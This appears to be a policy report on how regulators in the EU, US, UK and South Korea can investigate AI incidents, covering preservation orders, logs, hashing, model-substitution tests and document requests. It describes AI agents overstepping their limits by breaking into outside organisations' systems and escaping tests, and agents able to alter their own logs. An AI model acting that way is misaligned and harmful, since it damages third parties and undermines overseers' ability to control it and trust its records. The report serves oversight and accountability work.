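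The AI Office has powers over the systems it supervises that it lacks over models. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act*, it can inspect premises, ask staff there for explanations, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data and documents. It can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone may make about these systems. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a violation to formally open an investigation, but it can use most of these powers before then.

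The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Commission could not interview people or inspect premises unless it took on the powers of a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. Article 75a now gives the AI Office those powers over certain systems, but not over models. Officials could therefore inspect a developer's European offices to investigate its chatbot, but not to investigate the underlying model. The article allows the office to use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act. This would seem to include a case about the model, though a company would probably object if the inspection looked like a pretext.

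A company that withholds evidence about an AI system can face daily payments of up to 5%, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo also describes draft rules from October 2026 that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

Article 74 gives regulators one of their strongest powers, access to the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Article 75a extends this power to the AI Office. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, so the power will be of little use until then because there will be few violations to find.

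### Laws in the United States, the UK and South Korea

No US federal law creates investigative powers specifically for AI models, so the FTC relies on its ordinary civil investigative demands.

States have focused on making developers disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly assessment of the risks from their internal use of models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

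California's SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they blow the whistle, and fines can reach $1 million per violation, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The public can also report incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 does not let officials demand a model or test it, but the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, can use general subpoena powers.

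New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could give Illinois evidence that a company would not have volunteered, but the auditor will probably collect it before anyone knows what a later investigation needs.

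Texas has gone furthest in listing what an official may demand. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a complaint through the attorney general's website can lead to a civil investigative demand. The attorney general may ask for:

- the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits
- the type of data used to program or train it
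- the categories of data it takes as input, and the outputs it produces
- the metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance
- its known limitations
- monitoring after deployment and safeguards for users
- any other relevant documentation reasonably necessary for the investigation

Several of these items call only for a "high-level description", so a company could arguably satisfy the one on training data by writing "publicly available web text and licensed content". Only the last item clearly extends to internal records, and it covers documentation, so a regulator would struggle to use it to demand working access to the model. The law also mainly prohibits specific intentional uses, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination, and would not obviously cover an agent that escaped from a test.

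The UK has no general AI law, so an investigator has to bring the case under another law, such as those that let the CMA and Ofcom order tests. The government's AI Security Institute can test models only if their developers agree. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

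South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science ministry demand materials from an AI company and send officials to its premises if the ministry suspects certain violations or receives a complaint. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

The table covers only powers in these laws, so it leaves out the general subpoena powers of state attorneys general. A dash means that the law's main provisions do not give officials access to that kind of evidence.

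| Law | Documents | Testimony | Premises | Datasets | Model access | Weights | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Yes | — | — | If needed to judge compliance | Yes | Yes | If needed to judge compliance |
| EU AI Act: systems under Article 75a | Yes | Staff explanations during inspections | Yes | For high-risk systems | Yes | Probably, as data | Yes, and can order the company to keep them |
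| FTC Act (general law) | Yes | Yes | — | If relevant | No express power | Probably, if relevant | If relevant |
| California SB 53 | Frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Texas AI law | Yes | — | — | Description | — | — | Possibly, as other documentation |
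| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Yes | — | Yes | Probably, as materials | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, as materials |

### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. They went to more than 30 companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients, but a spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Most requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the office, according to Cornelißen, so the exercise was closer to a supervisor's survey than to an accusation.

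Each of the August letters was titled "Simple request for information". Answering a simple request is voluntary under EU competition law and under Article 75a, which requires the AI Office to tell the recipient so. A developer's lawyer could reasonably wonder whether answering the letters was voluntary too.

The requests were almost certainly binding, whatever their title. Article 91, which covers requests to model developers, does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

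The best argument against fining a company for ignoring a letter is that Article 91 requires the letter to warn of fines for false or incomplete answers but not for silence, so the company might complain that it had no fair warning. No court has ruled on this. The AI Office could avoid the dispute by dropping the word "simple" or stating in each letter that a reply is compulsory.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins came later. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

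The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

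If proceedings open in January, about six months will have passed since the disclosures. AI companies can replace a model in less time than that, and Article 91, unlike Article 75a, does not let the office order a company to keep anything.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal tests

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have a defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company has put into service.

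Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. On this view, an agent that escapes from a test may break hacking laws and expose its developer to claims for damages, but no one has supplied it as a product.

The Commission has given two answers about when the act applies that do not fit together well. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the act in the testing phase, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Yet the Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. If so, the company may have broken the act before anything escaped, by failing to assess the risk of the test. People familiar with the case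 made a similar argument to Bloomberg about risk assessment during internal research.

The argument that the act covers a model's whole life has more support in the text. Under Article 55, developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which is often before release. These duties would mean little if the act covered nothing that happened before a sale. But Article 2(8) is explicit, and Scannell's side can reply that the duties become enforceable only once the model is on the market.

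The exception for real-world testing does not fit an accidental escape well, because the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data. The Commission could still argue that the exception applies because the agents acted on real computers, and *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, describes the boundary between laboratory research and real-world use as blurred.

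Much may depend on whether the models in the tests were already on the EU market, which the companies know. The exemption covers only testing "prior to" release, so a company testing a model it already sold would have difficulty relying on the exemption. If the model was a newer version of one on sale, the company and the Commission could argue about whether it counted as the same model. If the company never released the model, the Commission would have only the two contested arguments above. The AI Office should therefore establish early which version ran in each test and when the company first offered it in the EU.

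A legislature could avoid most of this argument by giving the regulator power to investigate whenever a model affects computers outside the developer's control, whether or not the developer has released it.

### The American cases

SB 53 applies to models that a company uses only internally, but its definition of a reportable incident is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, reportable incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, when either results in death or bodily injury. No reports suggest that the break-in hurt anyone.

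The definition also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk". An unsupervised cyberattack by a model can qualify only if it contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The attack on Hugging Face was this kind of attack, but it fell far below both thresholds.

The closest fit in the list given by California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission. But the final law counts deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Breaking into another company is not in itself deception of the developer, and OpenAI could argue that the rest of the agents'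 conduct did not meet this standard. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, so a doubtful case may never reach the state.

Federal investigators used older law. The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report listed by Bot Mutiny. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

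The FTC could therefore question executives within weeks, which the AI Office has no power to do in a case about a model. But the FTC has to connect what it finds to unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and the immediate victim here was a technology company. A case about misleading safety promises would fit its law more easily than a case about the break-in itself, and it would need evidence of what the companies told customers as well as what the agents did.

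On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The suit could give the state evidence that SB 53 does not. Each side in a civil case can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, and California's rules also let a party ask to inspect and test things, including electronic records. A judge might therefore have to decide whether the state's experts can run the model. But OpenAI can oppose each demand, and the state had to make its allegations before it could use any of these tools.

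## Preserving models and logs, and proving they are genuine

In an AI case, a regulator should order the company to preserve evidence before asking the questions that usually open an investigation, because evidence can disappear while officials draft those questions and lawyers argue over them. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company usually removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. If an agent using that API caused harm on 1 March and the regulator's first letter arrived on 15 April, the inputs and outputs from the day of the harm would normally already be gone from the logs.

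An order to keep evidence, known as a preservation or retention order, is less of a burden on a company than a demand to hand the evidence over. The material stays where it is, and the regulator can lift the order if the case ends without action. Model weights are also easy to store. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The logs of a popular chatbot are harder to keep because they are far larger and full of private conversations.

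### What disappears first

People who investigate ordinary computers copy the working memory before the disks, because switching off the machine erases the memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers that start with the evidence that vanishes fastest.

| | Layer | What it holds | What it takes to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips | The model's internal activity while it answers | Special recording set up before the incident; rarely practical today |
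| 2 | Context window | The full text the model was processing, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | A log made at the time |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | Messages between the model and its tools | A network recorder that was already running |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer | The working state of the software that runs the model or agent | A copy of the memory, though tools for reading AI software's memory are poor |
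| 5 | Serving logs | Requests, responses and which model handled them | Logging that was switched on |
| 6 | Document store | The documents the model can look up | A dated copy, since the contents change |
| 7 | Agent traces and memory | The agent's saved actions and notes | Connecting software that records them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints (saved versions) | The results of training | Access from whoever holds them, usually the developer |
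| 9 | Training data and records | How the developer produced the model | Access from the developer |

Their rule is to collect the shortest-lived evidence within reach first, even when more durable evidence would prove more. A preservation order usually comes too late for the first four layers, because little of this evidence outlasts the event unless someone was already recording it. Only a duty to record in advance, like the rule that airliners must carry flight recorders, can help preserve it.

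This ranking is untested, and the order may differ from company to company. For example, a shop's AI assistant may draw on documents that change every hour, while its logs are kept unchanged for a year. An investigator should first ask each company what it deletes automatically, and when.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the longest-lasting evidence, which can do most to explain an incident's cause, is often the hardest for outsiders to reach. The organisation that first notices the harm is often a deployer, which may have logs and tool traces but never had the weights.

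A regulator will often need to send two orders on the first day, one to the deployer and one to the developer. The order to the developer is urgent too because, although weights keep well as files, the developer can replace the model behind its API without telling anyone and later delete the old version.

### What a preservation order should name

An order to "preserve the model" would leave too much open. If xAI had kept only Grok's weights in May 2025, it could have lost the altered system prompt that it blamed for the chatbot's behaviour. A useful order would name:

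- the weights of every version that handled the relevant requests, and the records of which version answered which request
- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word
- the system prompts, with the time of every change
- the filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs
- the retrieved documents as the model received them, and a dated copy of the store they came from
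- the tool traces, including what each tool sent back
- the random seeds, where the system uses them (a seed is a number from which a computer generates a series of random choices)

Together these make up a snapshot, a preserved copy of a model and its settings at a given time. Investigators need one for replay, which means running the model again from a recorded situation, often with one detail changed, to learn what caused its behaviour. Even a complete snapshot may not reproduce the original answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the result can also depend on how the software prepared the input and on the state of outside tools, which may have changed since.

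The order should also give the dates it covers and require the company to switch off automatic deletion for the material it names. It would help to make the company state in writing which employee did this and when. Otherwise, the legal department may promise to preserve the material while a nightly deletion program keeps running because no one told the engineers.

### What the law makes companies keep

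Article 75a(6)(b) of the EU AI Act expressly lets the AI Office require an operator to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" to assess compliance. The act counts deployers as operators, so an order about ChatGPT could go to a bank that uses it as well as to OpenAI. "All data" probably includes model weights.

It is less clear whether the office can order retention before it formally opens an investigation. Paragraph 2 allows early use of the powers in paragraph 1, but the retention power is in paragraph 6, which describes it as an addition to those powers and does not mention timing. Paragraph 6 probably allows early use too, since it does not require an open investigation and a late retention order would often be pointless. A legislature copying the provision should state expressly that the power can be used before an investigation opens.

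The AI Office has no matching power over general-purpose models. If a company sells a chatbot built on its own model, the office could order it to keep the weights as part of a case about the chatbot. It could not do so for a model that the company has only tested internally. The office's best substitute is to immediately request the records most likely to be lost and set a short deadline. But a request does not stop routine deletions before the company replies.

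The act also requires some companies to keep logs before anyone investigates. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months under Article 19, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

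A six-month retention period is short for an investigation. A job applicant who suspects discrimination might complain to a national authority after seven months, by which time the employer could lawfully have deleted the log. The required log may also contain less than an investigator needs, because Article 12 requires events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but does not expressly require the full text of every input and output. The log might show that a hiring system rejected someone at 14:02 but not what input the model received.

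These logging duties do not apply to general-purpose models as such or to chatbots that are not high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed them for high-risk systems. When a provider investigates a serious incident involving a high-risk system, Article 73 prohibits it from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. The provider may then alter the system, so an authority that wants the original would still need to order the provider to preserve it.

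### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case shows how much can go wrong even when a judge has clear authority to order preservation. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the same court is handling similar cases from other publishers. One question is how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles. The best evidence is its output logs, which record users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

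The publishers asked the court in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep these logs. According to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Order* (2025), she at first refused to require "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had told it to delete. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May the judge ordered it to keep and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

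In June 2025, OpenAI objected that the order was "sweeping, unprecedented" and threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. If someone deleted a conversation about their health or marriage, OpenAI would have to keep it indefinitely because of a lawsuit that had nothing to do with them. The order affected users of ChatGPT's free and most paid versions, and many API customers. It did not affect the Enterprise version, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose inputs and outputs OpenAI never logs. A preservation order cannot cover records that never existed, so a regulator would need a power to have them created, like the CMA's under section 69.

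District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his view that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining chats would show less infringement than had occurred. The inference is reasonable, but it only weakly justifies keeping everyone's deleted chats, since people delete chats for many other reasons.

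The two sides later agreed to narrower terms. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), signed in October, ended as of 26 September OpenAI's general duty to keep new data. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed. A regulator could likewise start with a broad order for a few weeks, then narrow it to specific accounts or types of request once officials know what they are looking for.

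Getting the logs from OpenAI took longer than preserving them. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the plaintiffs sought 120 million in July and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, stripped of personal details, while reserving the right to ask for more. OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million, arguing in a December 2025 memorandum that disclosure on this scale violated the rule that evidence demands must be proportionate. Stein rejected the argument on 5 January 2026.

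OpenAI had by then delivered a first version, on 15 December, with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 for each of the 20 million conversations. Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January. In March the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from two collections of 78 million and 10 million, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. That made them especially useful, because later logs would show how ChatGPT behaved with the filter.

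On 9 July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the order of May 2025. They also allege that it told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so. They rely on sworn testimony from an OpenAI employee, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

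Their complaint about the 20 million conversations is the most instructive for a regulator. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them before delivery, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. Missing entries can bias the results from a random sample if they are related to the question under investigation. An agency can reduce this risk by having the company copy the whole sample on the day it is selected, and leaving arguments about privacy and redaction until afterwards.

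OpenAI denies wrongdoing. *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on disclosure. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that it called the disputed practices routine in a heavily contested case. OpenAI's timeline of the lawsuit, with entries up to the end of October, lists no ruling on the motion. The judge had also not decided the main copyright question by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

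### Checking that the model is the right one

A company may hand over the wrong model, by mistake or on purpose. The simplest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

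A developer could send the regulator the hash of each model on the day of release, which would reveal nothing useful about the weights. If the regulator obtained the model a year later, it could calculate the hash again and compare the two. The regulator needs the first hash before any dispute begins, because a hash that the company calculates after an incident proves only that nobody has changed the file since the hash was calculated.

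A matching hash shows that the copy is the file the developer registered, but not that the developer used that file to answer the public's questions. A mismatch can also be innocent, because companies often store weights less precisely to save money, which changes the hash but often barely changes the answers. A developer should therefore register every version it serves, and separately register the system prompts, filters and settings.

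If no earlier hash exists, the regulator can ask the public service and the supplied model the same questions and test whether the answers could have come from the same source. Researchers have mostly developed such tests for customers who suspect that a seller has substituted a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to leading models, and tested 24 endpoints, or points of access, at three of them. Some endpoints sold under one model's name gave results that matched a different model. The study does not treat this as proof that the sellers intended to deceive.

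*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why a customer struggles to prove that a provider has substituted a different model. The customer has no weights to compare with, and a dishonest provider can recognise test questions and send only those to the real model, or mix answers from the real model and the substitute. A regulator with the weights does not have the first problem. To reduce the second, it should use accounts that the provider cannot link to it and ask questions that look like ordinary traffic.

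One method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), compares the service's answers with answers from a reference copy that the auditor runs. In one version, the auditor takes one answer from the service and 100 from the copy for each question, scores them all and records where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers to many questions tend to rank near one end, the two differ in some way.

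Unfortunately an honest company can also produce a difference by changing the temperature or adding a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such changes from a swapped model. It uses the reference copy to calculate how surprising each word or word fragment in an answer is. An answer's score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

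where $s_t$ is the surprise at fragment $t$, $H_t$ is the surprise the copy would expect on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance, which measures how much the surprise normally varies. If an answer's total surprise is 70, the expected total is 40 and the square root in the formula is 8, the score is 3.75.

The method next finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance around zero. This adjustment corrects for changes that affect every answer, such as a different temperature setting. The method then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest variation would normally produce. An occasional answer from another model tends to stand out even after the adjustment.

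The experiment used 143,955 responses and covered 26 honest endpoints serving two models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. No honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The researchers then replaced some of the claimed model's answers with another model's. The table gives the share of swaps that the test caught when the substitute answered 10% of 200 requests.

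| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, host's default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, an older version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a related model | 89% | 100% |

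Across all 16 combinations of substitute and settings, the median detection rate was 99%. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the rate from 33% to 62% in one case and from 69% to 93% in another, but the test still never caught the older Qwen model on its developer's platform under default settings. Even when that model answered a quarter of 200 requests, the test caught it only 7% of the time. The same model was much easier to detect on another host, so the way a company runs a model can hide a swap.

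This failure is worrying for a regulator, because a company that hands over the wrong model is quite likely to hand over a neighbouring version of the right one. But the experiment replaced at most a quarter of the answers, whereas a regulator would often be checking whether the whole model differs, which should usually be easier to detect. In the same paper's comparison, a rival method, the rank test, caught none of the 10% swaps, although API-TAIL's developers adapted and ran it themselves.

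The test costs less than $0.16 in API charges for 200 requests, so a regulator could use it routinely. A positive result should lead to more questions rather than an immediate fine, because a regulator that tested 30 honest services, each with the highest false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about two of them. A negative result is weaker evidence that the models match than a positive result is that they differ.

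Comparing the supplied copy with today's service also doesn't show whether the copy is the version that was running during the incident. If the company has since changed the service and hands over the new version, the two will match. Investigators could instead try scoring answers saved from that time, since the calculation needs only the inputs, the answers and the weights. They would need the full original inputs, which is another reason to save the context window.

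A reliable record, made at the time, of which model gave each answer would settle the matter. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this "model version attestation", and say it should tie an observed behaviour to the model version, settings, retrieved documents and surrounding software at a given time. The server could attach a timestamp and hashes of these components to each answer, and sign the record with a secret digital key. Anyone could later check that nobody had altered the record.

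The AI Act does not define such a mechanism. A signature proves only that the holder of the key made the record, so a company that controls both the key and the software could sign a false one. Some processors can reduce this problem by measuring the software they load and signing the result with a key that the company cannot read. Even then, someone independent has to check that the software identifies the right weights and that all traffic goes through those processors.

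### Records that a company or an agent could falsify

A log is usually data on a computer, and whoever has permission to write to it may be able to change it. A company can delete an entry or set up its logging so that embarrassing events are never recorded. An agent may be able to do the same if the software that runs it stores the log where the agent can change it. A separate system should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

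Hashes can make later tampering visible. The logging system calculates a hash for each new entry $e_n$ together with the previous hash:

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1},e_n)$$

If each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, changing Monday's entry changes every hash after it. If the company also sends the latest hash to an outside body each night, it cannot rewrite Monday's log on Thursday without creating a mismatch with the hashes it already sent. This does not prove that Monday's entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything.

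To check a developer's records, investigators need records from people the developer does not control. If an agent breaks into a hospital's server, and the hospital's log shows 340 requests from the agent's address in 20 minutes while the developer's transcript shows 290, someone has to explain the other 50. A cloud company's network and billing records can show when a model was running and how much computing it used. Payment companies have transaction records, and customers may have saved the answers they received.

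These records also expire, and their holders may not know that anyone needs them. The FTC could compel a cloud company or a hospital to hand them over, but the AI Office could only request them in a case about a general-purpose model.

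## Demanding documents and questioning staff

A log can show that an agent broke into a hospital's server at 03:10, but neither the log nor any test of the model can show that an engineer had warned a manager about the risk in May. To find out about the warning, investigators have to search the company's records or question the people involved.

Suppose two developers' agents escape from tests in the same way. The first had tested for this behaviour and found nothing, and it shut the agent down within minutes of an alert. The second had seen four earlier escapes and carried on because a launch date was close. An investigator who had only the models could not tell them apart. Under the EU's AI Act, the difference could decide whether a developer is fined, because the Commission can fine it only for acting intentionally or negligently.

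### A model request

The request below is for a case in which an agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into someone else's computers. It assumes the regulator has already ordered the developer to preserve its records.

| | What the developer must provide | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A timeline of the test and the response, naming everyone who took part | Who knew about the escape and when, and whom to question |
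| 2 | Records that identify every model version, system prompt and setting in the test | Which model acted, and whether the company was already selling it |
| 3 | Training-run records for those versions, including restarts, changes of data and staff notes | Whether the behaviour appeared after a particular change, and whether staff noticed |
| 4 | The reward design, including scoring rules, instructions to human raters and discussions of bad behaviour that scored well | Whether training encouraged the conduct, and whether anyone knew |
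| 5 | All evaluations of hacking or escape, by staff or outsiders, with raw results, including failed and abandoned evaluations | What warning the company had, and whether it published only the good news |
| 6 | Plans for relevant tests that nobody ran, with the reasons | Whether the company avoided finding out |
| 7 | Safeguards that staff considered for the test and rejected, with the reasons | Whether the company could have prevented the escape, and at what cost |
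| 8 | Records of the decision to run the test, including objections and the name of whoever approved it | Who accepted the risk, and on what information |
| 9 | Every monitoring alert between the start of the test and the shutdown, with what staff did about it | How long the company could have known before it acted |
| 10 | Messages about the test between the people named in item 1, from 30 days before it to 30 days after | What staff believed at the time |
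| 11 | Reports of earlier incidents of the same kind, and of what the company changed afterwards | Whether the company should have expected the escape |
| 12 | Statements about the safeguards to customers, investors and regulators, with drafts | Whether the company misled anyone |

In item 4, reward is the score that training uses to make some behaviour more likely. A company might give an agent one point for each security puzzle it solves and deduct nothing for leaving the test network. The code would contain those numbers, but only a message such as "it keeps going outside, but the scores are great" would show that someone had noticed the problem and carried on.

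Item 5 specifies raw results because a summary can be accurate and still mislead. A model that escapes in 8% of runs has a 43% chance of not escaping in any of ten runs, so a company could truthfully report ten runs without an escape and leave out the forty before them. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

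Outside evaluations can mislead too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have given evaluators very little time and limited access to details of their models. The regulator should therefore also ask what the evaluators requested and did not get.

The items are most useful together. If the first alert came at 03:12 and someone first wrote "is this ours?" at 09:40, items 9 and 10 suggest that nobody acted for almost six and a half hours. The investigator would still have to ask whether anyone was on duty.

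### The FTC's demands of 2023 and 2025

The FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand in 2023, and the Washington Post published a partly redacted copy that July. Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a law firm's summary, counts 49 questions and 17 classes of documents. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data or harmed people, for instance by letting ChatGPT make false statements about them.

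Several of the FTC's questions resemble items in the model request. The agency asked about training data, safety checks before launch, the retraining of models and a March 2023 leak of users' data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the FTC also asked who took part in training and what role human feedback played. The Washington Examiner's *FTC investigating ChatGPT over allegations it harmed consumers by publishing false information* (2023) reported that the agency told OpenAI to "suspend any routine procedures for Document destruction".

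But many of the questions the law firms describe concerned policies and procedures. A company can truthfully describe its procedure for approving a release without mentioning that staff skipped it last time. Items 8 to 10 of the model request therefore cover what particular people did.

The FTC does not appear to have announced any outcome, though the inquiry may still have found something. Such investigations are normally confidential, and ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* notes that many end without enforcement and that the agency only sometimes publishes a closing letter. Without a published outcome, outsiders cannot tell whether the 49 questions produced useful answers, so the demand is better evidence of what an agency can ask than of what works.

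According to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies in September 2025: OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, xAI, Snap and Character.AI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* has 23 items and gave each company 45 days to send sworn answers.

These questions were better for finding out what a company knew. For each assessment of harm before release, the company had to list every safeguard it had considered or tested, say whether it adopted each one, and explain why it rejected any. It also had to give the job title of whoever approved the release and hand over all documents about concerns that employees or contractors had raised. If a company had considered ending conversations with children after an hour but dropped the idea because usage would fall, it would have to disclose this to answer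 completely.

The FTC was studying an industry, though, and a regulator investigating an incident has to ask narrower questions. It needs the names of staff, not just the job titles that are enough for a study. It may also need the alerts from a particular night, which the FTC did not request because it was not investigating a specific event.

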